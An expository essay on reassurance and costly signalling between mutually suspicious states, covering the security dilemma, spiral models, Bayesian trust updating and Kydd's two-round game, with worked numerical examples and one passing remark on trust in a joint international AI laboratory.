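# Reassurance and costly signals of benign intent between mutually suspicious states

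## Why states cannot read each other's intentions

In international relations, reassurance is action by which one state tries to raise another's confidence that it means no harm. States need it when both would gain from working together but neither knows the other's motives. Suppose two governments are considering a shared project, such as an arms agreement or a joint laboratory. Both would gain if both kept to the bargain, but each can suspect that the other has joined to exploit it, by taking its secrets or by secretly pressing ahead while its partner holds back. A government that thinks this likely enough will stay out. If both reason this way, the project fails even though both sincerely wanted it.

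Officials sometimes put this reasoning on paper. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum's writer classed the advantage Britain would gain by building a line alone as defensive, and the advantage Russia would gain by doing the same as offensive. If both built, he wrote, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He concluded that Britain should build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

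### The security dilemma

John Herz gave the security dilemma its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has reason to fear attack, so it acquires power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power, even if none of them wants conquest.

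The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached an idea similar to Herz's at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he wrote that people see only the enemy's sins during a war, but that long afterwards a historian often finds that each side was half right and that a "terrible predicament" lay behind their quarrel. In *History and Human Relations* (1951), he called this predicament "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats could overcome it. Herz was more hopeful and thought leaders who understood the dilemma could soften it, and scholars are still divided in roughly the same way over what leaders can do.

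Later work mostly uses Jervis's version of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that even states with no wish to exploit anyone may compete. Jervis notes that inside a country, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States have fewer ways to protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid Germany's coast, cut off its trade and take its colonies, whatever the British intended.

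Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that a government that knows its own arms to be defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, and so takes a neighbour's objection as proof that the neighbour has aggressive plans. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which claimed the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. His reasoning ignored the possibility that the Soviet Union was peaceful but frightened. Jervis also takes the opposite mistake seriously. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War.

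### Two kinds of state

Both mistakes concern a state's *type*, meaning what it wants, which it knows and other states do not. A government that buys missiles because it fears invasion differs in type from one that buys them in order to invade, even if their missiles are identical.

Most of the argument needs only two types of state. A *trustworthy* state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who cooperates, and an *untrustworthy* state has the reverse preference. (Other writers call the first benign or security-seeking and the second hostile or greedy.) Cooperating means keeping to the bargain, and defecting means breaking it or arming against the partner. The payoffs below come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), which reports a laboratory experiment based on a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Each number is the payoff to the state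 in the top left corner.

| Trustworthy state | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| It defects | 1 | 0 |

| Untrustworthy state | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| It defects | 2 | 0 |

When both states are trustworthy, they are playing a *stag hunt*, a game named after a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Each hunter prefers the stag but will stay at his post only if he expects the others to stay. When both states are untrustworthy, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. An untrustworthy state does better by defecting whatever its partner does (it gets 2 rather than 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the partner defects), so in a single round it always defects. When a trustworthy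 state is paired with an untrustworthy one, the game is a mixture of the two, and the trustworthy state cannot tell it from a stag hunt.

The tables differ only in the column where the partner cooperates, because only the untrustworthy type gains by taking advantage of a cooperative partner. Both types lose the same amount when a partner takes advantage of them, so both have the same reason to be afraid.

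*Trust*, written t, is the probability that one state assigns to the other being trustworthy. If Britain thinks there is a 30% chance that Russia would honour a deal it could profitably break, Britain's trust in Russia is 0.3. Suppose that a trustworthy partner would cooperate and an untrustworthy one would defect. For a trustworthy state, cooperating is then worth 2 with probability t and −1 otherwise, an average of 3t − 1. Defecting is worth 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, an average of t. Cooperating is therefore better when t is above one half. Two trustworthy states whose trust in each other is 0.4 will both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

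*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of the problem. Jervis, who relied on both games, listed complications of his own. The one most relevant to trust is that a state's intentions can change. A state content with the status quo may become dissatisfied, and its present leaders cannot bind their successors. Even a correct reading of a partner's intentions may therefore become outdated.

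### How an act can change trust

A state cannot observe its partner's type, but it can observe some of what the partner does. In the standard account, it should use *Bayes' rule* to update its trust based on these actions. To get its new trust, the state multiplies its prior trust by the probability that a trustworthy state would have acted as the partner did, then divides by the overall probability of that act, counting both types.

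In a hypothetical case, a state's trust in its partner is 0.4, meaning it sees a 40 percent chance that the partner is trustworthy. The partner then agrees to admit inspectors, as nine in ten trustworthy states and three in ten untrustworthy ones would. The chance that the partner is trustworthy and agrees is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that it is untrustworthy and agrees is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Agreement therefore raises trust to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.18), or about 0.67. This is above the one-half threshold, so a trustworthy state would now cooperate. A refusal would have cut trust to about 0.09.

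An act changes trust to the extent that trustworthy and untrustworthy states differ in how likely they are to take it. The two types *separate* when they act differently and so reveal themselves. If every trustworthy state admitted inspectors and no untrustworthy one did, a single invitation would raise trust from 0.4 to 1. The types *pool* when they act alike, which leaves trust unchanged. Jervis gives the example of fortifications, which Hitler built as well as France, even though they look like the mark of a state that only wants to be left alone. An aggressor also likes to have one frontier covered. The German foreign minister reportedly said in 1936 that once the western defences stood, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not reach them and would change their policies.

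*Cheap talk* is a statement that doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff, whether true or false, such as a foreign minister's assurance that his country seeks only peace. In the tables above, both types want their partner to cooperate. The trustworthy state wants to cooperate in return, and the untrustworthy state wants its payoff of 2. Both will therefore give the assurance, so under Bayes' rule it leaves trust unchanged.

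*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) identifies situations in which talk does not help even two states that already think well of each other. In its model, the countries are unsure about the military situation rather than each other's character. If attack has the advantage over defence, they are in a prisoner's dilemma; if defence has it, they are in a stag hunt. Each country gets its own reading of which holds, and at least one reading is slightly imprecise. A country whose reading clearly indicates that attack has the advantage will defect. A country with a slightly safer reading worries that its partner's is worse and that the partner will defect, so it defects too. The same reasoning then applies to each successively safer reading. Provided that defecting is not too risky, both countries always defect, even when each is certain that the game is a stag hunt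 and certain that the other is certain of it. Letting one country send messages beforehand, from any finite list, changes nothing. This is a strong result about talk, but as Yoder and Haynes point out, the model includes no other form of communication, so it leaves open what a costly signal could do.

A *costly signal* is an act that is informative because an untrustworthy state would lose more by it, or gain less from it, than a trustworthy one. Scrapping landing craft, for example, is a much greater sacrifice for a government that plans to invade than for one that does not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down. That covers many real cases, but losses that fall equally on honest and dishonest senders do not help the receiver tell them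 apart. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states more exactly that an honest sender need not lose anything by signalling, and that the signal is more credible the more a dishonest sender would lose by sending it.

### The dispute over whether conduct reveals intentions

Realists, who explain world politics by the lack of any authority above states, have long disagreed about whether states can reliably signal benign intent in practice. *Offensive realists*, the best known of whom is John Mearsheimer, hold that no state can know another's intentions well enough to rely on them. In their view, a prudent state must act as if the other were hostile, so even two states that want only security end up competing. Sebastian Rosato has made the most detailed case for this view. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic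 character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it wants. In a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he examines supposed examples of mutual trust, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He concludes that these governments were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result.

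Offensive realists also argue that restraint is an unreliable signal of benign intent, an argument their critics call the Goldilocks problem. Restraint exposes even an honest state to attack. If that danger is serious, a trustworthy state will not dare to show restraint, but if it is slight, an untrustworthy state will readily do so too and wait for a better moment to attack.

*Defensive realists* such as Charles Glaser accept the same starting point but draw a weaker conclusion from it. They argue that competition is risky too, since it guarantees a hostile relationship with a state that may have been harmless, so a state in doubt may do better to try cooperation. They add that a state can reveal its intentions by cutting its offensive forces or passing up an easy conquest, because either would be a large sacrifice for an expansionist. Jervis had argued that states content with the status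 quo can identify each other when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Kydd goes furthest, arguing that a rational, trustworthy state can set itself apart with a first gesture of the right size, however low trust is at the start. Glaser and Kydd were among the scholars who replied directly to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015).

Part of the disagreement is about how much confidence a state needs. Rosato asks whether great powers can reach *confident* conclusions, and the payoffs above require only a trust of one half. But that threshold depends on how bad it is to cooperate alone. Changing the −1 in the trustworthy state's table to −10 raises it to about 0.91. Jervis thought that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states able to withstand a betrayal can risk trusting others. Rosato's doubts therefore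 carry more weight when a betrayal could be fatal than when it would do little harm. But they do not show that conduct is uninformative, because a rational state has to raise its trust somewhat when it sees an act that trustworthy states perform more often than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states, though it might still describe how real leaders think.

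Yoder's later article accepts part of the pessimists' case but not their conclusion. He finds that reassuring an opponent is harder than convincing it that one is willing to fight, for three reasons. A rising power has reason to behave well now and reveal its aims once it is stronger. The usual signals of good intent leave even honest senders more vulnerable, so some of them hold back. And the receiver often cannot tell whether a concession reflects general goodwill or only indifference to that particular issue.

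Both camps are arguing about conduct that outsiders can see, such as fleets, forts and annexations. Jervis expected a would-be attacker to reveal itself because it must first build offensive weapons, which takes time and is almost always impossible to disguise. He thought inspection could relieve much of the remaining worry. Intentions are harder to judge in a joint AI laboratory, where several states build and control advanced AI models, because much of a member's contribution would consist of code, training data and technical judgement that its partners may be unable to check in full. If a member wanted to damage the shared model covertly, its work could look like everyone else's, and any fault its partners discovered could pass for an honest error. Under Bayes' rule, the partners can learn little about a member's intentions from an act they do not see, or from a mistake that a trustworthy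 member might also have made.

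## How suspicion grows between rational states

In a *spiral*, each side's defensive steps lower the other's trust and prompt it to take defensive steps of its own. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, blamed the First World War on something like this. According to *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), Grey thought that each side took the other's arms purchases as hostile, which fed an arms race, a web of alliances and much aggressive posturing.

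Scholars often use the word "spiral" loosely. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and that research suffered for it. He writes that any self-reinforcing conflict is commonly called a spiral. He treats the security dilemma as only one of three sources of spirals.

### Suspicion without bias

Jervis explained spirals partly by psychology. Governments that know their own arms are defensive tend to misjudge a neighbour who objects to them. If this were the only cause, spirals would be errors of reasoning that a careful government could avoid.

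Kydd (1997, *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*) asked whether suspicion would still grow if nobody made such errors. In his model of an arms race, each state is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and each gathers private intelligence about the other that is usually but not always right. A state may therefore be trusting or fearful, and its neighbour does not know which. The states choose whether to build weapons and whether to attack, and later get a second chance to attack. The model assumes that striking first brings an advantage, because otherwise two trustworthy states would have no reason to fight.

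In one equilibrium of this model, trustworthy states build weapons only if they fear their neighbour, while untrustworthy states always build. A neighbour that sees new weapons cannot tell whether the other state built them out of fear or greed. Suppose the neighbour's trust is 0.7 and it thinks that half of all trustworthy states are fearful. The chance that the other state is trustworthy and builds is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the chance that it is untrustworthy and builds is 0.3. A neighbour that reasons correctly therefore lowers its trust from 0.7 to 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.54.

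How far trust falls depends on how frightened the neighbour thinks the builder is. If the neighbour were sure that the builder was afraid, it would expect weapons from either type, and its trust would stay at 0.7. If it were sure that the builder had nothing to fear, its trust would fall to zero. Under Jervis's bias, a government cannot imagine frightening anyone, so it assumes that its neighbour has nothing to fear and draws the worst conclusion from the neighbour's arms. This bias worsens the spiral, but Kydd's model produces a spiral even without it.

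Trust can also rise in the model, because a state that refrains from building arms gives its neighbour evidence about its intentions. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which arms races and war are especially costly, are the most likely to refrain in order to signal benign intentions.

### The trust threshold

How far trust can fall before cooperation ends depends on the payoffs. Let L be what a trustworthy state loses by cooperating, rather than defecting, when its partner defects, and let G be what it gains by cooperating when its partner cooperates. With the payoffs in the previous section, both are 1. Cooperating is worthwhile when t × G is at least (1 − t) × L, which means that trust must reach

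t* = L ÷ (L + G).

This gives the earlier threshold of one half. If betrayal cost 3 instead of 1, it would be 3 ÷ 4.

This calculation assumes that a trustworthy partner will cooperate, but the partner faces the same choice and will cooperate only if it trusts the other state enough. Suppose state A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is trustworthy, and a 60% chance that B, if trustworthy, trusts A enough to cooperate. A should then expect cooperation with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is below one half, so A defects. In the extreme case that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, everyone knows that one state is trustworthy, but that state doubts its partner and so defects. Its partner foresees this and defects as well, despite knowing that the state is trustworthy.

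Even states that trust each other completely may not cooperate if they act at the same time. A trustworthy state that expects its partner to defect does better to defect too, because it gets 0 rather than −1. If both states expect defection, both defect, which confirms their expectations.

Cooperation requires less trust when the states move in turn. If A moves first and B sees the move before responding, A gets 0 by defecting, because B will defect in reply. If A cooperates, it gets 2 from a trustworthy partner and −1 from an untrustworthy one, so cooperating is worthwhile when 3t − 1 is at least zero, where t is the probability A assigns to B being trustworthy. This lowers the threshold from one half to one third. Two states that each trust the other at 0.4 could therefore cooperate if one went first, though not if they moved together. The benefit depends on B reading A's move correctly.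 If B mistakes cooperation for defection with probability π, A's threshold becomes 1 ÷ (3(1 − π)), and once π passes one third, going first requires more trust than moving together.

### An ambiguous incident

Suppose a state believes with probability 0.8 that its partner is trustworthy, and then a patrol crosses a border or a shipment of controlled equipment goes missing. In a given year, such an incident has probability 0.1 if the partner is trustworthy and 0.4 if it is not. The probability that the partner is trustworthy and the incident happens is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that it is untrustworthy and the incident happens is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Because these are equal, trust falls to 0.5, the threshold at which the state could either cooperate or not.

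A second incident of the same kind gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a trustworthy partner and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for an untrustworthy one, so trust falls to 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The state now defects, even though nobody has proved anything against its partner.

Of every 100 trustworthy partners, 81 would get through two years with no incident, and only 1 would have an incident in both years. Across many partnerships, though, a few honest ones will end this way.

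A quiet year is also evidence, but weaker than an incident. Its probability is 0.9 with a trustworthy partner and 0.6 with an untrustworthy one, so it multiplies the odds of trustworthiness by 1.5, while an incident divides them by four. It takes four quiet years to offset one incident. If the partners stop cooperating, they have less conduct to observe and may lose even this chance to rebuild trust.

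These results depend on the accuracy of the two probabilities. Suppose that honest partners really have such incidents three years in ten, because the border is badly marked. The first incident should then lower trust only from 0.8 to 0.75. An observer who still uses 0.1 will arrive at 0.5, even if the arithmetic is correct. Psychological bias can enter here by making observers misjudge how often honest partners have accidents. The calculation also treats the two incidents as independent. If one reckless officer caused both, the second adds much less evidence.

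### How many spirals are tragic

A spiral is *tragic* when both states are trustworthy and would have cooperated had they known this about each other. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd argued that tragic spirals probably make up a small share of real conflicts, and that this share shrinks as states become better informed. He thought most spirals involve at least one state that deserves the suspicion.

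In the model behind this claim, each state receives a report on whether the other is trustworthy before both act. Suppose that 80% of states are trustworthy, that all states know this, and that 90% of reports are correct. A favourable report raises a state's estimate of the chance that the other is trustworthy to 97%. An alarming report lowers it to 31%, and the state defects. Both states are trustworthy in 64% of pairs, and in 19% of those pairs at least one state receives a false alarm, so 12% of all pairs end in tragic conflict. The other 36% of pairs contain an untrustworthy state and end in conflict anyway. About a quarter of all conflicts are therefore tragic. If 99% of reports were correct, that share would fall to about 3%.

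Tragedies, in which trustworthy states defect on each other, would not become widespread if trustworthy states were more common. They happen when trust is low, and if states judge the odds correctly, trust is low only where untrustworthy states are fairly common. If 98% of states were trustworthy and everyone knew it, an alarming report of the less accurate kind would lower trust only to 0.84, and states would continue to cooperate.

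The claim therefore depends on governments judging the odds correctly, which Jervis doubted. If nine states in ten were trustworthy but every government put the chance that another state was trustworthy at 0.4, every pair would defect and 81% of the conflicts would be tragic. Kydd's argument shows what to expect of well-calibrated states, but how well calibrated real states are has to be judged from the historical record. Even the standard example is disputed. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* points out that many historians attribute aggressive aims to the continental powers before 1914.

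### Misread acts

Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute Kydd's claim without appealing to bias. In their model, states learn about each other from conduct, which they can misread. They distinguish *misperception* (reading an act wrongly) from *misunderstanding* (not knowing how the other side has read one's own acts), and illustrate misunderstanding with Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said that his country's policy had not changed and that China's had, and the Chinese defence minister said nearly the reverse. Most Americans saw House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a serious escalation.

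In their model, two states play many rounds and take turns moving first. The second mover usually sees what the first did, but sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection. Suppose each state starts with trust of 0.8 and misreadings happen 5% of the time. With the payoffs above, a state moving first then needs trust of about 0.35 to cooperate.

Suppose A opens by cooperating and B misreads it. B's trust falls from 0.8 to 0.17, so B defects when its turn comes to move first. What happens next depends on whether A knows about the misreading.

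If the misreading is public, A expects B to defect whether or not B is trustworthy, so A learns nothing from the defection and its trust stays at 0.8. A cooperates again at its next turn, and B has a 95% chance of reading that act correctly. In this model an untrustworthy state never cooperates, even as a trick, so one correctly read act convinces B that A is trustworthy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two trustworthy states in this position end up cooperating with probability 1.

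If the misreading is private, A sees only that B has defected. B may be untrustworthy, B may have misread A, or A may have just misread B. After weighing these possibilities, A lowers its trust to 0.28, which is below 0.35, so it defects at its next turn. B expected either type to defect here, so it learns nothing about A and defects again. After this single misreading in the first round, the two trustworthy states never cooperate again.

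The trap arises only if misreadings are rare. If they happened 10% of the time, A would find an innocent explanation easier to believe, and its trust would fall only to 0.43. A would try again, because it would then need a trust level of only 0.37 to do so.

The outcome changes again in the third version, where a state knows only what its partner appeared to do last time, as when each generation inherits a quarrel without knowing how it began. A misreading again sets off a run of defections. But the longer the two sides have had to fall into conflict by accident, the less either can learn from the conflict about the other's character. Eventually a trustworthy state judges the quarrel uninformative and cooperates, and peace lasts until the next misreading. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 to 1902, lived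 more peacefully for four decades and fought again from the 1940s until a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Hard-liners negotiated that agreement, so more moderate aims do not explain it.

Better information only partly solves the problem. The table shows the short-memory model's results for two trustworthy states, with the same payoffs and starting trust as before.

| Chance of misreading an act | Rounds from one fresh start to the next | Share of rounds in which at least one state defects |
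|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 14 | 7.2% |
| 0.1% | 134 | 6.5% |

When misreadings are rarer, conflicts start less often but last longer, because an apparent defection is stronger evidence that the partner is hostile. Making misreadings fifty times rarer reduces the share of time spent in conflict by only a third, and that share never falls below about 6%, however rare misreadings become.

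Tragic conflict can therefore persist as information improves, but this does not mean it is common. If 80% of states are trustworthy, the last row of the table implies that about a tenth of all conflict is tragic, since pairs with an untrustworthy member are always in conflict. This is consistent with Kydd's "small proportion", though other numbers could give a larger one.

In the model, a mediator that only reduces misreadings makes conflicts rarer but longer. One that also raises initial trust does better, and so does one that lets each side learn how the other has read its acts, because this makes private misreadings public. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may be among the most important things international organisations do.

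The states in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model are also unusually short-sighted, since each cares only about the present round. None will accept a loss now to win trust later. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a more forward-looking leader could get states out of a trap of mutual suspicion, especially by an act that is hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 Rugby World Cup wore the jersey of South Africa's team, until then a symbol of apartheid.

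### Private reassurance and leaks

The preprint *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds reassurance to the short-memory model. Before the two sides act, an older member of one group can send a costly private message of peace to a younger member of the other. In the proposed equilibrium, senders from trustworthy groups use the message only some of the time, and only if they believe they saw hostility when they were young. Senders from untrustworthy groups imitate them just often enough to leave the receiver undecided.

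Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that private reassurance makes conflicts between trustworthy groups less frequent but no shorter. In their model, groups can mistake friendly acts for hostile ones and hostile acts for friendly ones, and a conflict ends only when someone makes the second kind of mistake. With a 5% error rate, that takes 20 rounds on average. Nobody sends the reassuring message if its cost is too high, but if the cost is low, even a trustworthy sender sends it and then defects, hoping to profit from the receiver's goodwill.

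The proof has gaps that weaken these findings. A receiver who understood the low-cost case would know that every sender was about to defect, and so would never cooperate. By the proof's own formula, senders with peaceful memories have more to gain from the message than senders with alarming ones, because they think the receiver is more likely to be trustworthy, but the proof treats them as having less to gain. Where senders go on to cooperate, their messages should end some conflicts as well as prevent others. The claim about duration is best treated as a conjecture.

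The preprint's argument about leaks is simpler and more convincing. If there is even a small chance that a message and its outcome become public, later generations can base their expectations on that record. A leaked success may lead everyone to expect cooperation and keep cooperating for good, while a leaked failure may lead everyone to expect defection, after which no message will persuade anyone. Both patterns can sustain themselves for the same reason that two trustworthy states acting simultaneously can settle into either cooperation or defection.

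The model cannot predict which pattern will follow, because that depends on how audiences react. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges where institutions can rally people around a first success, and private channels elsewhere. They also cite Katagiri and Min's study of documents from the Berlin Crisis, which found that elites often believed private statements more than public ones.

### Doubts about what the other believes

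In the models so far, states have doubted each other's character. In Acharya and Ramsay's model they doubt the military situation instead, and the result, outlined in the previous section, is bleaker. The argument depends on what each country believes about the other's beliefs, and is easier to follow with numbers.

Suppose a score measures how far military technology favours defence. At zero or below, attack has the advantage and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above zero, they are in a stag hunt. One country reads the score exactly, and the other's reading may be off by up to 1 in either direction. Each therefore believes the other's reading lies within 1 of its own, with every value in that range equally likely. Suppose also that a country loses 3 if it cooperates and is betrayed, so in a stag hunt it will cooperate only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner will too.

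1. A country with a reading below −1 knows that attack has the advantage, so it defects.
2. Any other country must be 75% sure that its partner's reading is above −1. That requires a reading of at least −0.5 of its own, so every country below −0.5 defects.
3. It must now be 75% sure that its partner's reading is above −0.5, which requires a reading of at least 0.
4. The same reasoning raises the bar to 0.5, then to 1, and so on without end.

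No reading is high enough to make a country cooperate. A country with a reading of 10 is certain that defence has a large advantage, that its partner knows this, and that its partner knows that it knows. It still defects, because a little over twenty rounds of the argument raise the threshold for cooperating above 10.

The unravelling depends on the 75% requirement. With the original loss of 1, a country needs to be only 50% sure, and the bar stays where it started. If it needed less than that, the bar would move down and cooperation could survive. The unravelling therefore happens to countries that would lose more from being betrayed than they would gain from cooperating with a willing partner, which is the same condition that raised the trust threshold above one half.

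No foreign ministry reasons through twenty layers of belief, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep fears about how others see them. They think their model fits the crisis before the First World War, when governments were unsure what the new military technology favoured, better than the one before the Second, when the problem was Germany's aims. They do not claim that the model vindicates offensive realism in general, because it does not predict when real situations will meet its conditions.

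### The limits of talk

Talking does not always reduce suspicion between two governments. In a 1907 interview with a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph*, Kaiser Wilhelm II tried to reassure Britain by claiming that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. According to *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, the interview only made relations with Britain worse.

Wilhelm's claim was implausible, but even a plausible one would have been cheap talk, which states offer whether or not their intentions are benign. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov show that cheap talk carries no information in their model for this reason.

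The difficulty is just as serious when countries are unsure about the military situation. In one version of Acharya and Ramsay's model, each country's reading of that situation comes in whole steps. Suppose a country has the lowest reading at which either side would ever cooperate after hearing the right message. A partner one step lower will defect, but it sends that same message because it too wants the country to cooperate. The message therefore cannot rule out the partner the country has most reason to fear, so the country defects after all. In this version, talk fails no matter how many messages are available. When readings vary continuously and each country can send one of two messages, Acharya and Ramsay prove the same failure only for cases where defecting against a cooperator is nearly as good for a country as cooperating with it. They leave open whether some richer exchange could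 work.

Diplomacy is more effective in some other models. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied an arms race in which each state is unsure how costly the other finds it to arm. They found that talk could greatly reduce the risk of an arms race, and could bring it close to zero if states that always arm were very rare. Acharya and Ramsay attribute the difference to what the states are hiding. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, some states gain a great deal by defecting and others lose little by being betrayed, so they weigh the same message differently and their choice of words reveals some information. When both countries are guessing at the same military facts, their interests in being believed are too similar for their choice of words to do this.

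States may still be able to reassure each other. Acharya and Ramsay left out costly signals in order to study diplomacy, and they suspect that such signals would often work where talk does not. But actions can fail as talk does if states give up too little. Kydd noted in his 1997 article that a concession with no military value is cheap talk, which an aggressive state would readily offer too. A persuasive concession has to be risky enough to deter an aggressor from making it, but not so risky that an honest state would not dare to.

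## When a cooperative gesture separates trustworthy from untrustworthy states

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out how risky a gesture must be to reassure the other state, and he returned to the problem in his 2005 book. In his game, two states play two rounds. In the first, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again in the second, main round. For example, two rivals might each pull a few battalions back from their border before deciding whether to demilitarise all of it.

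The main exchange uses the payoffs from the two earlier tables, so each type gets 2 from the outcome it likes best and loses 1 if it cooperates alone. In the opening exchange, every payoff is multiplied by α, the *first-round stakes*. If α is 0.2, a state that cooperates alone loses 0.2 instead of 1, and a trustworthy state gets 0.4 instead of 2 from mutual cooperation. Both states start with the same trust, t, and both know it.

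An untrustworthy state in this game can either defect at once for a small gain or cooperate first to win its partner's confidence, then defect when more is at stake. A cooperative gesture is convincing only if the stakes make an untrustworthy state prefer to defect at once.

### Four patterns of play

Yoder and Haynes list four equilibria of the game. An equilibrium is a combination of plans in which no state could do better by changing only its own plan.

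When trust is at least one half and the stakes are low, both types cooperate in the opening exchange. Suppose trust is 2/3 and α is 0.5. An untrustworthy state that cooperates gives up 0.5 now for a two-in-three chance of gaining 2 later, so it imitates the trustworthy type. The gesture therefore leaves trust at 2/3. A trustworthy state still cooperates in the main exchange because its trust was already high enough, but its partner betrays it a third of the time.

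When trust is below one half and the stakes are high, both trustworthy and untrustworthy states defect throughout. If trust is 1/4 and α is 2, a trustworthy state that cooperated in the opening exchange would probably be cooperating alone, and would lose twice as much as it would by cooperating alone in the main exchange. Offensive realists expect states to defect everywhere, and their prediction is correct in this part of the game.

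When trust and stakes are both low, untrustworthy states imitate the gesture some of the time. If they always did, the gesture would reveal nothing and nobody would cooperate afterwards, so they would have no reason to imitate it. If they never did, everyone would believe the gesture, and an untrustworthy state would gain by imitating it. If trust is 1/3 and α is 0.4, one untrustworthy state in ten imitates in equilibrium. The gesture then raises trust to 0.83, but trustworthy states cooperate only 60% of the time in the main exchange because each expects the other to hesitate. At that rate, an untrustworthy state breaks even by imitating, since it gives up 0.4 and expects to gain 2 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.4.

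A cooperative gesture separates trustworthy from untrustworthy states when trust is low and the stakes are neither too small nor too large. Every trustworthy state cooperates in the opening exchange and every untrustworthy one defects, so after one round each state's trust in the other is either 1 or 0. Two trustworthy states then cooperate in the main exchange.

In a fifth equilibrium, which exists at every level of trust and stakes, every state defects in both exchanges because it expects the other to. Kydd and, following him, Yoder and Haynes set this equilibrium aside as unrealistic, arguing that states that trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle on defection when a better outcome is available. Yoder and Haynes add that a cooperative opening move also leads each state to expect cooperation next. Setting the equilibrium aside is reasonable, but it means the game shows when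 reassurance can work without guaranteeing that it will.

### How large the gesture should be

The separating range follows from two calculations, one for trustworthy states and one for untrustworthy states. Both assume that states are already playing the separating pattern, so everyone believes that a state that opens with cooperation is trustworthy.

An untrustworthy state that defects in the opening exchange reveals itself and gets nothing from the main one. If it imitates a trustworthy state instead, it gives up α in the opening exchange whatever its partner does. Against a cooperator it gets α rather than 2α, and against a defector it gets −α rather than 0. In return, it wins the chance to exploit a trustworthy partner in the main exchange. That is worth 2, and the probability of having such a partner is t. Imitation therefore costs α and brings in 2t, and the untrustworthy state declines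 to imitate if

α ≥ 2t.

A trustworthy state that cooperates in the opening exchange, rather than defecting, gains α if its partner cooperates and loses α if its partner defects. On average it gains tα − (1 − t)α, which for trust below one half is a loss of α(1 − 2t). In return, it gets 2 from mutual cooperation in the main exchange if its partner is trustworthy, which is worth 2t on average. It takes the risk if α(1 − 2t) is no more than 2t, or

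α ≤ 2t ÷ (1 − 2t).

Both types of state expect the same reward, 2t, from a successful gesture. An untrustworthy state always loses α by making the gesture, whereas a trustworthy state loses α only if its partner is untrustworthy. If its partner is trustworthy, it gains α, because it would rather cooperate with such a partner than exploit it. As trust falls, a trustworthy state expects to meet trustworthy partners less often, so its expected loss from the gesture approaches that of an untrustworthy state.

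| Trust (t) | Smallest α that deters imitation | Largest α a trustworthy state will risk | Width of the range | Excess of largest over smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.33 | 200% |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 | 0.0004 | 2% |

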